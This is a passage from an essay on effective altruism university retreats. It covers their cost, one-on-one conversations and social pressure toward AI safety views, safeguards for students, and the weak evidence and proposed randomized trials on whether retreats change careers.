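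The organizer felt much closer to these students than to any previous group of fellows and expected much better feedback, but it looked about the same as for an ordinary fellowship. More of the students stayed involved, though. Two joined a more advanced fellowship straight away, one signed up for another retreat, and one came to later events. If all four were newcomers, as seems likely, only one of the five newcomers had stopped participating.

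That is far higher than 10%, but the comparison isn't fair because of how the retreat's students were recruited. Of 21 students who filled in the group's general application, only four were interested in the retreat, and it was the first choice for only two. The organizer filled most of the other places by personally inviting people who already seemed thoughtful or excited about EA, and about half of them accepted. These students might well have stayed involved after a fellowship too.

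The retreat was also expensive, at about $9,000 for eight students. That is $1,125 each, compared with roughly $130 to $150 each for a fellowship with books and meals. Including the professionals' time, a retreat for 12 students takes 230 hours of work by the organizer's figures, and a fellowship of the same size takes 92. The organizer adjusted that ratio from 2.5 down to 1.7, partly because the organizers themselves benefited from the weekend, but even 1.7 times the work is a lot for a small group.

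The organizer was undecided about which format was better and planned to try again that winter with more students. One attendee had suggested a shorter retreat, and two had suggested assigning reading beforehand. The organizer was also interested in combining the formats, perhaps with four weeks of reading and discussion followed by a retreat. Groups that hold a retreat at the end of an intro fellowship already do something similar, so they don't have to explain all of EA in a day.

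## One-on-one conversations and social pressure

In a one-on-one, a student can ask a question that felt too basic for the group session, or admit to not wanting the career everyone else is excited about. Attendees often say these conversations are the best part of a retreat. But a long series of them convinced one student, Dave Banerjee, of something that Banerjee later decided had never been well supported.

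### Arranging the conversations

The easiest way to encourage one-on-one conversations is to leave time free and suggest a walk, as Levin's team did at Harvard. This works well for people who already know whom they want to talk to. Newer students often don't, or hesitate to approach a professional, so the first Midwestern team matched each of them with someone relevant at least once.

The organizers of a 2018 EA weekend in London also chose the pairs themselves, matching people who didn't know each other well but had something in common, such as an interest in the same cause. They had considered letting people choose their own partners, but worried that those who weren't chosen would be upset. As a compromise, people could write down a name at the end of the first day and put it in a box that only the organizers would open, but no more than four people did.

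In *A lesson from an EA weekend in London* (2018), Saulius, one of the organizers, reports that half-hour one-on-ones were rated the most useful of 14 activities, averaging 6.8 out of 10, followed by career discussions at 5.9. Some people gave everything a low score because Saulius had changed the description of the scale just before handing out the survey, but one-on-ones still ranked first after a correction for this. The weekend took place in an office and people slept elsewhere, so the result doesn't depend on overnight stays.

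Saulius later ran an event with three one-on-ones per person followed by a picnic, and almost everyone who was asked preferred it to an ordinary social. A group could copy that on campus for the price of the food. But when a reader asked whether a series of campus walks could replace a retreat, Levin thought the walks would provide well under 80% of the value, even for the same amount of organizers' time, because they lack the "self-contained social world" of a weekend away.

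Conversations with guests need a different system because many students want to see the same few people. The imagined AI safety group has 14 students and four guests, and wants each student to talk to two guests. That makes 28 half-hour conversations, or seven per guest, which would take each guest three and a half hours. A guest who visits for only two hours can have four. The group could post each guest's free half hours with a few lines about their work, let every student book two, and open up any remaining slots on Saturday afternoon.

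If one guest is still too popular, several students can share an hour with them. A commenter on Saulius's post attended a retreat in Dortmund where groups of three to five discussed their careers for about an hour. The commenter found this quite useful but too short.

Students also need a way to find out who everyone is. In London, each person had one minute to introduce themselves to the whole room. Many were hard to hear and two disliked having to do it, so Saulius would use a shared document or a sheet on the wall instead. Organizers also shouldn't finalize pairs too early. Late cancellations and additions forced the Midwestern team to rearrange its pairs as the retreat was starting.

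### A useful half hour

Thirty minutes is usually enough for a one-on-one, according to *one on ones*, a guide for EA group organizers, though conversations about careers or donations may need longer. The guide recommends asking at the start how much time each person has, and listening for as long as you speak. Listening that much is harder than it sounds when you know the subject well and the other person doesn't.

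The London organizers gave everyone an optional list of questions in case they ran out of things to say. The first two were about when people realized they wanted to be altruistic and when they realized they cared about effectiveness. Some pairs spent a long time on these without getting much out of it, so Saulius moved them to the end. Next time, Saulius might suggest that people read the whole list and choose the question they are most curious about.

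For conversations about plans, the guide links to a model called TGROW, which stands for topic, goal, reality, obstacles, options and way forward. Suppose a second-year statistics student wants to ask a guest about AI safety research. The topic is what to do this summer, and the goal is to leave with something to try. The reality is that the student can code but has never trained a machine learning model, and the obstacle is that the programs they have heard of require research experience. Their options include reproducing a published result or asking a professor for a project. The way forward is to write to the professor by Wednesday.

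The guest in this example hasn't told the student what career to choose. The guide warns that unsuitable career suggestions can do harm, and advises organizers to get help if they aren't sure they are ready to give career advice. Guests know more about the field than most organizers do, but they may have met the student only 20 minutes earlier. They can safely describe what their own job is like and what they would want to know before applying for it.

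At the end, the adviser sums up the conversation and lists anything they have promised to send. The guide recommends taking notes during the conversation so that the follow-up email can include reading chosen for that person. For conversations about donations, it also suggests asking a few weeks later what the person decided, which would work just as well for career plans. The Midwestern team thought organizers should remind attendees, perhaps twice, to contact the people they had met.

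### The Midwestern ratings

In comments after the first Midwestern retreat, attendees consistently described one-on-ones as the most valuable part. Some wanted more time for them and more encouragement to schedule them. But the one-on-ones that the organizers had paired in advance averaged 3.6 out of 5, compared with 4 for the professionals' panel and 3.5 for the career sprints.

The organizers guessed that participants got more out of the conversations they started themselves than out of the scheduled ones. That is plausible, since by the second day students know who interests them. The survey can't confirm it, because participants apparently didn't rate spontaneous one-on-ones separately.

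Both results could also be true if some pairs were much better than others. Everyone hears the same panel, while a bad match spoils half an hour for only two people. If ten people rate their paired conversation, and five give it a 5 and five give it a 2, the average is 3.5. If all ten give the panel a 4, the panel has the higher average, yet half the group would still name the one-on-one as the best thing they did.

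Despite the score, the organizers were glad they had made the paired conversations compulsory, because they thought students would otherwise have had far fewer and less relevant one-on-ones. Some attendees listed feeling excluded from group conversations among the worst parts of the weekend, and scheduled pairings at least guarantee them someone to talk to. It probably makes sense to pair everyone once or twice early on, then leave plenty of time for people to choose whom to talk to.

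### Banerjee's retreat

Dave Banerjee, who had recently resigned as president of Columbia's EA group, argued in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023) that retreats can be manipulative. The essay helped change Levin's mind about them.

Three months after getting involved in EA, Banerjee flew to San Francisco for a large conference and had about 30 one-on-ones. Banerjee then went to a five-day retreat for people building groups around longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be a main priority. Banerjee enjoyed the conference but felt lost at the retreat. People kept bringing up ideas Banerjee had never heard of, and it was easiest to nod and say they made sense.

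After each conversation, Banerjee remembered not to change beliefs too much because of one person's opinion. But nearly everyone said that AI safety was the most important problem, and by the end of the retreat Banerjee agreed with them. Several months later, after rereading some criticisms of EA, Banerjee concluded that this belief had rested on poor reasoning. One of those criticisms, *bad omens in current community building*, was written by someone who had stayed out of EA along with several friends. It argues that student groups trying to attract many new people encourage bad reasoning and drive away the people EA needs most.

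Banerjee thinks retreats make people less guarded, partly because the place is unfamiliar. Disagreeing with an organizer draws attention, and a student who wants to belong may keep quiet. A student could read counterarguments in their room but would miss the conversations they came for, so in practice they have to trust the people talking to them. Reading the counterarguments afterwards is harder than it would have been before, because the student already believes the claim.

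People at the retreat and at later events also responded warmly when Banerjee claimed to be a longtermist who cared about AI safety, and didn't ask for reasons. After changing position again, Banerjee had to explain why. This is an odd way to treat newcomers, who are the most likely to be repeating an argument they don't understand.

Other people's experiences varied. One commenter had helped restart a university group but left because the others wouldn't discuss criticism of AI safety, and felt sure of being able to get funding by pretending to prioritize it. An organizer at the University of Waterloo had seen none of these problems and thought the title should have been about Columbia. Some people said that senior EA members in the San Francisco area had pressed them hard to justify their worries about AI. One of them suggested that students and group leaders are more likely to let a weak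 argument pass, especially in casual conversation, where concern about AI is normal and people question what is unusual. If that's right, weak arguments could go unchallenged more often at a student retreat than at a conference of professionals.

Some guests work for grantmaking organizations, which can add to the pressure. A student who hopes to apply for a grant has a reason not to tell one of these guests that the case for AI safety seems weak, even if the guest would enjoy the argument.

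Banerjee had also tried to recruit other students. In the last week of an intro fellowship, Banerjee asked five students which problem they thought was most pressing. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. Banerjee encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, Global Challenges Project workshops and advanced courses, and never followed up with the other three. Later, after running a retreat for new members from four universities, Banerjee felt like a failure for not having convinced any of them to take EA seriously, despite knowing this wasn't supposed to be the goal.

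Will, a commenter who had felt similar pressure about his own beliefs, thought groups drift this way because new AI safety researchers are much easier to count than people who have thought carefully and reached their own conclusions. Feedback forms also don't measure whether attendees reached their own conclusions. Farestvedt found that attendees often listed taking particular causes more seriously as a benefit of their retreat, and Banerjee would presumably have written the same thing on the last day.

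Banerjee suspected that the essay exaggerated how much facilitators influence students. The people who become very involved may mostly be those who already thought in similar ways. That would explain why nearly every committed member Banerjee knew had settled on AI safety, since the others would have left, but it doesn't explain Banerjee's own case as easily.

### Ten opinions, or one opinion ten times

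Banerjee was careful after each conversation and still ended up convinced. Some arithmetic shows how this can happen, and when it's a mistake.

Suppose a student thinks there is a 10% chance that AI safety is the most important problem to work on, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a thoughtful person would agree with the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. One person's agreement should then multiply the odds by 60/40, or 1.5, which is called the likelihood ratio. After a first conversation with someone who agrees, the odds are 1.5 to 9, or a probability of about 14%.

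That is a small change, and a cautious student might feel comfortable with it. But the opinions of ten people who had each thought about the question independently would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, or by about 57.7. The odds would become 57.7 to 9, a probability of 86.5%.

This reasoning is sound if the ten opinions are independent. But if all ten people are repeating one essay, the student has heard one opinion ten times and should still be at 14%. The table gives some other possibilities, and in every row the student hears ten people say yes.

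| Who the ten people are | The odds should multiply by | The student should end up at |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people who each worked it out independently | 57.7 | 86.5% |
| The same, but two privately disagree and say yes to fit in | 11.4 | 56% |
| Ten people relying on three independent sources | 3.4 | 27% |
| Ten people repeating one source | 1.5 | 14% |
| Ten people invited because they already agreed | 1 | 10% |

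In the second row, each hidden disagreement should have divided the odds by 1.5 instead of multiplying them. Two students who pretend to agree out of politeness can therefore badly mislead everyone else.

The last row is probably closest to Banerjee's retreat. An event for people building longtermist groups will be full of people who take AI risk seriously, whether or not they are right to. Their agreement mostly reflects who was invited, so it gives a student very little evidence about AI.

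The numbers are invented, and in real conversations people give arguments as well as opinions. A student who understands a good argument has a reason to change their mind that doesn't depend on how many people believe it, but they shouldn't count the argument again when the next person repeats it. The table also doesn't show that AI safety is unimportant. A student who ought to leave the retreat at 14% might reasonably reach 90% after a few months of reading.

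It helps to keep track of where advice comes from. In *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, Madeleine L (2026) describes learning something or changing views at least slightly after every one-on-one at a conference in Oxford. The notes roughly record who suggested what, which is useful because many points came up in several conversations, and they present the advice as possibilities to test. A student at a retreat could also ask each person where they first came across the idea, since six people who got it from the same podcast count as one source.

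### What people said in reply

Jessica McCurdy, who led the Centre for Effective Altruism's university groups team, thanked Banerjee and apologized, because Banerjee had attended one of the team's events. McCurdy disagreed that retreats work mainly by lowering people's defenses. She argued, much as Levin had, that they give students time to think and show them people who have acted on these ideas.

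McCurdy conceded that retreats are "high-variance", meaning some go much better than others, and that organizers could do more to make them humble and welcoming. McCurdy had often felt out of place at early retreats but still found them hugely valuable, partly because of having another community to go home to, where people would argue back.

Banerjee and McCurdy seem to be describing different kinds of retreat. Banerjee had five days of networking and no time to read, whereas McCurdy was defending time to reflect. An organizer can tell from the schedule which kind they are running. If all the free time goes to more conversations with people who agree, students have no more room to think than on campus, and probably less.

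The Centre also tries to catch the problem earlier. According to McCurdy, roughly the most common reason it turned down a group for support was that the organizers agreed with EA ideas without understanding them or the main arguments around them. It asked applicants to respond to several counterarguments in their interviews. That should improve the organizers' own reasoning, but it can't do much about a retreat where all the guests already agree with each other.

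A commenter who had worked with CFAR, an organization that teaches reasoning techniques, was more worried than McCurdy. CFAR's workshops had deliberately used the same intense atmosphere to make people open to new ways of thinking. The commenter had always thought this was risky but accepted it because the workshops taught people how to think without pushing any conclusion. Many of the staff were extremely concerned about threats to humanity's survival, yet the commenter never heard anyone at a workshop apply the techniques to AI safety. After learning that university retreats were using a similar atmosphere to win people over to a cause, the commenter became much less keen on recruiting students through them.

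When planning a retreat, it is useful to distinguish sessions that teach a method from those that push students toward a conclusion. A forecasting workshop or a concept swap teaches a method, which students can use to argue against the organizers. A closing session in which everyone announces which cause they now support pushes them toward a conclusion. The distinction is harder to apply to an AI safety retreat, where the choice of subject already suggests a conclusion. But students who have finished a course on AI safety and want help finding a project have mostly chosen the subject before they arrive, so there is less to push them into.

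Several people objected to a different claim in Banerjee's essay, that something has probably gone wrong if a student with no background in AI finishes an intro fellowship believing that AI safety is the most important problem. One commenter asked whether people also need a background in climate science before prioritizing climate change, or in development economics before prioritizing poverty. Many students have no background relevant to any major problem, and it would be strange to forbid them from having a priority.

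Banerjee had made an exception for mainstream causes, which students have more reason to take seriously from the start. The commenter thought this just meant deferring to society at large, which doesn't choose its causes very reliably either. Others pointed out that introductory AI safety courses need little technical knowledge and that two students out of five is weak evidence of groupthink.

The objection seems right about technical background, since a student can follow an argument about why a powerful system might be hard to control without knowing how to train one. But it doesn't address how Banerjee treated the five students, which is more worrying than how they voted. One critic offered a better test than technical background, which is whether students can explain their reasons in their own words or only repeat phrases they have heard. An organizer can try this in any one-on-one.

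### Safeguards

University students are adults, and many go to retreats because they want to meet persuasive people. Organizers can't remove all of those people's influence and shouldn't try to, but they can make it easier for students to check what they hear, disagree with it or leave.

Reading time helps students, who otherwise can't look anything up. Organizers could set aside a quiet hour on Saturday after the first round of conversations, which is about 4% of the waking time on a two-night retreat. They could also send out two or three pieces a week before, including at least one serious criticism. One commenter on Banerjee's essay had found no substantive criticism in an EA group's AI safety reading list, and thought that objections from real opponents were worth more than ones written by supporters trying to be thorough.

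Assigning people positions to argue, as BlueDot Impact did at its Context Week, protects those who are afraid to disagree. If an organizer tells someone to argue that AI risk is overblown, others can't hold the argument against them or learn from it what they really think.

Participants should do some reading first, because people can't argue well about something they know nothing about. The London weekend had a workshop on productive disagreement, in which people marked whether they agreed with a list of controversial statements and then looked for someone who had answered differently. The workshop scored only 4.8 out of 10. One person complained that disagreements were hard to find because many statements were too difficult to have a confident view on, and Saulius thought many people hadn't known enough about the topics.

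Inviting skeptical guests addresses the problem in the last row of the table. A yes from one guest carries some information when the organizers have also invited people who might say no. Skeptics should have one-on-one slots like any other guest, since a single talk on Saturday morning won't balance 20 private conversations. It's also kinder to invite two, so that neither has to spend the weekend defending their position alone. One commenter praised an animal advocacy conference for holding a panel on whether EA had relied too much on numbers. Some of the speakers believed that EA had done their movement more harm than good.

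Guests who agree with the student can help by asking why the student holds that view. Banerjee wanted experienced people to do this much more often, even if some newcomers then changed their minds. Another commenter suggested making it normal to ask for the strongest counterargument to a claim someone has just made. Such questions may be uncomfortable for the guests as well. A different commenter had asked several people working full-time on AI for the best arguments against longtermism, and none had much of an answer.

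Some of the pressure is about friendship more than belief. Banerjee thought it was a bad sign when people felt they would lose friends if they stopped seeming useful to the cause. *On retreats* describes an event where people shared personal goals with a small group, and the others tried to help. These goals, such as making friends or getting out of their comfort zone, didn't depend on having the right opinion about AI.

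A delay before big commitments gives the excitement time to fade. Organizers could ask students to wait at least three weeks before changing degrees, turning down jobs or making public pledges, and to talk first to someone who wasn't at the retreat. Smaller steps don't need a delay. A student who applies for a summer research program on Sunday can still turn down the place in April, so there is less reason to worry if organizers encourage students to apply before they go home, as long as nobody has to. Three weeks wouldn't have been enough for Banerjee, who needed months, and waiting does little good if the student talks only to people from the retreat during that time.

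A retreat also needs a short code of conduct and a named person whom anyone can approach about bad behavior, because the measures above don't help a student whom a guest keeps asking to go for a walk alone. *Resources for group organizers on supporting a good culture* (Wise, Darnell and Low, 2026) links to advice on both. The guide that recommends half-hour one-on-ones also recommends meeting in public and making it obvious that the invitation isn't a date. These precautions matter more at a remote house, where a student can't easily go home.

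Two contacts are better than one, in case a complaint is about one of them, and at least one should have no part in deciding who gets invited back. They should explain what they can and can't keep private before hearing any details. Organizers can also ask the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team for help, anonymously if they like, and can find out how it would handle a problem before sharing specifics. Students should know about one exception to the team's usual confidentiality. If a complaint concerns someone who works at the Centre, the team has to inform the Centre's lawyers and may have to pass the case to human resources.

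The contacts should also have a car or money for a taxi, since someone who wants to leave at midnight may be an hour from campus and need a ride as well as someone to call.

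## Judging whether the retreat changed anyone's career

Some organizers believe weekend retreats move students into AI safety careers, and a few have guessed how often, relying mostly on what students said at the retreat or soon afterwards. Hardly any organizers have checked what the students were doing a year later, and apparently no student group has compared its attendees with similar students who wanted to come but couldn't.

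### What organizers have claimed

In 2022 michaelchen asked Levin how many people significantly change their plans after a retreat. Levin replied, "not with much confidence", that the typical attendee gets slightly more into EA, and guessed that 5 to 10% "can have major priorities shifts". That would be two or three students at Harvard's retreat for about 32 people. Levin's example of such a shift was someone who likes EA as a way of thinking about climate policy and comes away alarmed about threats to humanity's survival.

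Levin described only personal cases in that reply. After a retreat for group organizers, Levin went from preparing for a general policy career to treating EA community building as one of two top priorities. After Icecone, another event, Levin switched from probably working on biosecurity to probably working on AI policy or on EA itself. The second change is smaller than the climate example, since people in biosecurity and AI policy often try to reduce the same kind of risk. The guess is also about priorities, which a student can change without taking a different job.

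*Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that "multiple participants at each" of the groups' two AI safety retreats in the fall of 2022 said they were significantly more likely to pursue careers in alignment research or related fields, including policy and outreach. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. The organizers thought the retreats had been unusually impactful, even compared with other retreats.

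If "multiple" means at least two, and nobody said this at both retreats, at least four of the 85 attendees said it, or about 5%. The true number could be much higher. The 85 include guests and mentors who already worked in the field, so the share among students must have been higher. But the organizers gave no survey figures, and they wrote at the end of the same semester, when they could report only what students intended to do. They had also invited many of their most engaged intro fellows, some of whom were probably already heading towards AI safety.

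Kairos makes the least specific claim, though it may have the best data. When it took over the Global Challenges Project, Topaz wrote that the project's workshops had "a strong track record of motivating highly talented people" to work on AI safety and biosecurity. Kairos based this on data it had seen but didn't publish. It also believed that a workshop's impact on participants was within an order of magnitude of that of SPAR, its mentoring program. Taken literally, that could mean anything from a tenth of SPAR's impact to ten times as much.

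Kairos had good reason to check the workshops' record before taking them on, though by the time it announced the takeover it was also recruiting someone to run them. Open Philanthropy's *Global Challenges Project General Support November 2024* (2024) records a grant of $496,000, the second that year, which suggests that the funder also liked what it had seen. But the published description gives no results, so outsiders can't check whether the workshops changed anyone's career.

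### The Midwestern survey

The organizers of the first Midwestern retreat, in April 2022, published students' survey answers from before and after the weekend. Many groups could run a similar survey, and they would face the same problems.

| What the organizers asked students | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| How connected they felt to their own university's EA community (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| How connected they felt to the wider EA community (1 to 5) | 2.9 | 3.4 |
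| How much they enjoyed being part of the wider EA community (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| How many people in EA they would feel comfortable asking for a favor | 6.4 | 12.5 |
| Students who put their chance of pursuing a high-impact career at 60% or more | 15 of 21 | 4 of 7 |

Students seem to have made friends, and the number of people they could ask for a favor almost doubled. Their career answers show no clear gain. The share of students at 60% or above fell from 71% (15 of 21) to 57% (4 of 7), but it would have stayed at 71% if one of the three students who chose "40–60%" afterwards had chosen the next option up. Taking the middle of each range as the student's answer, the average was 71% before the retreat and 70% after it.

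Thirty people answered the first survey and 15 answered the second, but the career answers add up to only 21 and 7. The organizers put these questions only to students who had applied, so the larger totals probably include guests. If so, the other "after" figures in the table also come from about seven students. With so few replies, one student answering 50 instead of 10 would raise the average number of favors by nearly six, almost the whole increase.

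Nonresponse is the bigger worry. Suppose that before the retreat, seven of the 21 students knew an average of 12.5 people they could ask for a favor, and the other 14 knew an average of about 3.4. The average for the whole group would be 6.4. If only the seven well-connected students answered the second survey, the average would rise to 12.5 even if nobody had met anyone new.

That is an extreme case, since people who spend a weekend with about 40 others surely make some friends. A milder assumption is that the seven who answered started out average and the 14 who didn't answer gained nothing. The average gain would then be about two people instead of six. The career question has the same problem. Students may have skipped the second survey because they had lost interest in EA, or because they were busy applying for jobs.

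Publishing **matched pairs**, with each student's second answer next to their first, would have let readers see whether the seven students who replied to the second survey had changed their answers. The organizers instead compared the average answer on the first survey with the average on the second, which most of the first group didn't answer. A group can match answers anonymously by having people write the same code on both surveys, such as the last three digits of a phone number and the first letter of a street name. Pairs can't supply the 14 missing answers, but they do show whether the seven who replied had been unusual from the start.

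The 15 people who answered afterwards, including guests, were on average 87% likely to recommend the retreat, and 11 of them thought it had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. A student could think this without changing any plans. Those who still put their chance of a high-impact career below 80% mentioned feeling uncertain about EA or alienated from it, and worrying that they would end up stressed in a job they didn't enjoy.

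The organizers urged readers to be very cautious about the results and admitted that they had collected poor data on whether students had become more engaged. They were still about 75% confident that attendees would be more engaged in the following semesters than if they hadn't attended. They also wrote that attendees had made meaningful changes to their career plans, but didn't say how many attendees had done so or what they had changed.

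### What people said after 15 other retreats

Farestvedt studied far more retreats as part of a 2024 internship at the Centre for Effective Altruism, drawing on 15 interviews, the budgets and feedback surveys of 15 retreats, and conversations with staff who run events. Each retreat's organizers wrote their own survey, and most handed it out on the last day. The study is therefore a good source on what attendees value, but its surveys can't be combined into one figure for how many people changed careers.

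Most of the benefits that attendees reported were social, such as feeling more comfortable in the group. They less often reported progress on career plans or feeling inspired by a guest. Organizers most often said they had learned new skills and become more confident about running their group. The retreat also hurt most organizers' coursework.

Farestvedt also collected the most impressive stories. One person became more involved in EA at a Hungarian retreat in 2022, probably met a future employer there, and was later hired by an AI safety organization. Another knew nothing about EA before the same retreat and was later about to start an internship at a national EA organization. In a third story, the 2024 Midwestern retreat led to the founding of an AI safety group. Smaller steps were more common. Seven of 16 attendees from two retreats applied for a call with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that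 gives career advice, though Farestvedt didn't check how many got one.

Based on the typical sizes in the study, the 15 retreats probably had between 200 and 450 attendees in total. Two jobs among that many people would be 1% or less, but this isn't a success rate, because Farestvedt was looking for striking examples and had no way to find everyone who got a job later. Someone who filled in a form on Sunday afternoon and joined an AI company two years later would be missing from the count.

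Farestvedt also warned that the value of retreats might be more heavy-tailed than the study could show, with a few people accounting for most of it. If one attendee in 300 goes on to do something exceptional, an evaluator could study 15 retreats and never meet that person. This is plausible but hard to disprove, and a funder who accepts it would have to keep paying for retreats even without visible results.

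### Strong interest at UBC, and few new plans

Lucy and Josh are among the clearest cases of a short event changing what students did. After attending a Global Challenges Project workshop, they founded the AI safety group at the University of British Columbia, spent their final year building it, and then went on to work in AI safety. Their group's experience suggests that other students do not follow this path as easily.

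The group had hoped to get one to three students excited about AI safety. More than 50 people came to its launch event, and more than 50 took part in its programs in the first year. Josh expected many of them to change their career plans. The theory was that students put so little thought into choosing a career that strong arguments about AI risk would be enough to change their minds.

Lucy and Josh asked people in the fall introductory course how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. They got 22 anonymous answers after the first session and 16 after the seventh, and the answers had barely changed. While leading discussions, Josh hadn't noticed people changing their plans either. When the group invited students to do projects during a break, a few were interested but nobody did one. Only two people came when the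 group later tried a one-day version.

Yet about seven former participants now work in AI safety, and the founders guess that the group influenced at least some of those decisions. That is over 10% of the slightly more than 50 participants, which is higher than Levin's guess for retreats, although the UBC group doesn't list a retreat among its events. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that weekly courses work better. But the UBC figure suggests that some students who join an AI safety group will end up in the field whether or not they attend a retreat.

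Levin argued that students treat ideas in a classroom as something to discuss and not to act on, and would probably have expected the flat survey results. But the results are equally consistent with most students hearing the arguments properly and wanting to do something else. To tell these explanations apart, the UBC group would have had to send some of the students on a retreat and compare them with the rest.

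### Who comes, and when they answer

People who sign up for an AI safety retreat are more likely than their classmates to end up working in AI safety, even if the retreat is cancelled. They have usually finished a course, made friends in the group, and decided that the subject is worth a weekend. Organizers then often choose the keenest applicants. This is called selection, and it makes any retreat look effective to someone who only counts what attendees do later.

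Feedback forms filled in on the last day are also a poor guide to what students will do months later with an exam coming up, because the students have slept little, made friends and just heard everyone thank each other. EA Global, which runs large EA conferences, also surveys attendees about three months afterwards and considers those answers better for measuring impact. Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* reports that the organization behind a 2022 residential program for exceptional teenagers saw some unexpected engagement straight away but found the longer-term engagement disappointing.

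A later survey still depends on people being honest with themselves. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015) followed people who had been to a four-day workshop run by CFAR, whose reasoning exercises the Czech retreat borrowed. Keys was most suspicious of improvements on questions where the workshop might have taught people which answer was the good one. This is a serious problem for AI safety retreats, because students who have spent a weekend hearing that AI is the most important problem in the world know how the organizers would like them to answer a question about their careers.

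The CFAR study is a useful model in other ways. It surveyed people about a week before the workshop and again about a year later, then compared each person's answers. Of 196 people, 135 completed both surveys. They were more satisfied with their work or studies and felt less stuck in life, but their income and working hours hadn't changed.

Keys also tried to work out how much the missing 31% mattered. People who answer only after several reminders are probably more like those who never answer, so Keys checked whether they had improved less. The first tenth to reply had improved the most, but improvement differed little among the rest. The team then followed up with people from the two most recent workshops until 88% had answered, and found the same average improvement as in the whole sample. A student group with a list of attendees could do the same in an evening.

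None of this replaces a comparison group. A 20-year-old's plans can change a lot in a year without any retreat, because students choose majors, fail courses, start long-distance relationships and read news about AI. Suppose 10% of a retreat's attendees are doing AI safety work a year later, up from none. If 8% of similar students who stayed home are too, the retreat led about one attendee in 50 into that work.

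### Two attempts at a fair comparison

Leaf came close to testing a residential event properly in the summer of 2023. It had 755 applicants, so it could compare the teenagers it accepted with those it narrowly rejected. The groups should be fairly similar, and Leaf's managing director and a collaborator adjusted for known differences. Three months later, they found some signs of positive change, but fewer than they had hoped for given the cost. Leaf stopped prioritizing residential programs and moved towards online ones.

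Leaf's study is probably the most relevant evidence there is, and it's discouraging for anyone who thinks a few days away reliably changes people. But the participants were still at school, years from choosing a job, and three months is too soon to see most career changes. Leaf had also tried several variations that summer, some of which made the program worse, and thought the program had been less useful per person than the year before. Its public summary doesn't give the size of the effects, so it isn't clear whether the study ruled out a worthwhile benefit or just failed to find one.

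Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes randomized trials, though of career advice rather than retreats. The charity, which helps people find effective ways to work for animals, offered a one-hour advising call and an online course of about nine weeks. It randomly accepted half of the 134 people who applied for a call and half of the 321 who applied for the course, and sent the rest an apologetic email. Six months later, it asked all the applicants about their attitudes and any changes in their careers and other behavior.

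People offered help mostly reported more changes than those who weren't, though the two groups' attitudes were much the same. Animal Advocacy Careers called this tentative evidence that both services worked. But when the research organization Rethink Priorities reanalyzed the data with different methods, it found effects of a similar size, none of them statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced them.

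More people dropped out of the survey in the rejected groups, which is understandable, since the charity had turned them away. A commenter, David, thought this was serious enough that nobody could be confident the services had worked. If the rejected applicants who replied were unusually dedicated or unusually idle, the comparison is unfair, even though the charity had assigned applicants at random. Animal Advocacy Careers partly got around this by looking up people's jobs on LinkedIn, which didn't require a reply. Those results looked promising, but the ratings were subjective and most people had had less than a year to change jobs.

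### Designing a better test

In a better test of student retreats, organizers would reject unsuitable applicants, as they do now, and choose among the rest by lottery. They could still admit a few people they feel they must have, such as next year's committee, as long as they left those people out of the comparison.

Drawing lots means rejecting some good applicants, but a popular event does that anyway. It does less harm if organizers aren't very good at picking who will benefit. The evidence on how well they pick comes from intro fellowships and is mixed. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports that scores didn't predict who later became engaged, while *LSE EA's fellowship application scores moderately predicted* reports that they predicted this moderately well at the London School of Economics. Oddly, higher scores for written answers there were associated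 with less engagement. Neither group could learn much about the people it had rejected, and drawing lots would provide that information.

All applicants answer a baseline survey before anyone learns the result of the draw. It should ask what they plan to do next summer and after graduating, how likely they think they are to work on AI safety, what they have already done about it, and what they will do that weekend if they don't get a place. Questions about actions, such as whether a student has applied to a research program, are better than questions about enthusiasm because they have definite answers.

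The first follow-up comes after six months, when the excitement has faded and students have had time to apply for something, finish a small project or change their courses. A second follow-up after 18 months can show whether those steps affected their careers. By then, many final-year students will have a job or a place in graduate school, but first-year students will still be studying. The organizers should hold a separate draw for each year of study so that the two groups have the same mix of years.

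Someone other than the organizers should send the surveys, since it's awkward to tell a friend that their retreat made no difference. David suggested paying people enough that nearly everyone replies, and having their careers judged from LinkedIn by someone who doesn't know who received the service. For a retreat, that person would compare what each student planned at the start with what they are doing 18 months later, and decide whether the difference counts as a major change. The organizers should write down the rule for this decision in advance. The rule should also count moves away from AI safety, because a retreat that leads three students into the field and three out of it hasn't increased the number of people in it.

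CFAR also surveyed two friends of each participant, which might help with questions like whether someone is seriously looking for AI safety work. Friends can exaggerate too, but they haven't just spent a weekend at a retreat learning which answer the organizers hope to hear.

At the end, the organizers compare everyone they offered a place with everyone they didn't. The first group has to include people who accepted but didn't come. They are probably less committed than the students who came, and nobody can identify their counterparts in the second group, so leaving them out would reintroduce selection bias.

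If one campus group drew lots for places on its retreat, the organizers would have to turn away some of their friends, since most university retreats are open to all active members. Attendees would then tell those friends about the retreat, which might influence them too. One solution is to draw lots between whole groups. Willis reports a trial of adventure learning for 11- and 12-year-olds that did this with 97 British schools and tested both a five-day residential course and a five-day course at school. Including an on-campus version in a trial of retreats would show whether students need to leave campus. But a trial with whole groups needs even more people, so it makes more sense to begin with workshops whose participants apply separately from many universities.

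Some students who miss out will go to a different retreat. Organizers can't reasonably forbid this, but they should ask about it at each follow-up, because it makes the retreat look less effective than it is. Offering everyone who missed out a place six months later would be kinder and would probably get more people to answer the first follow-up. But it would ruin the 18-month comparison, which is the most important one.

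### How many people it would take

A single retreat has too few attendees to show whether it changes careers. If 5% of suitable applicants would make a major change in direction within 18 months anyway, and attending a retreat doubles this to 10%, then one or two of 15 attendees would change direction on average. There would still be about a 21% chance that none of them did, compared with about 46% if the retreat had no effect, so an organizer who saw no changes would have learned very little about whether the retreat worked.

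Researchers usually want a trial big enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and no more than a 5% chance of announcing one that isn't there. With two groups of equal size, a standard approximation for the number of people needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

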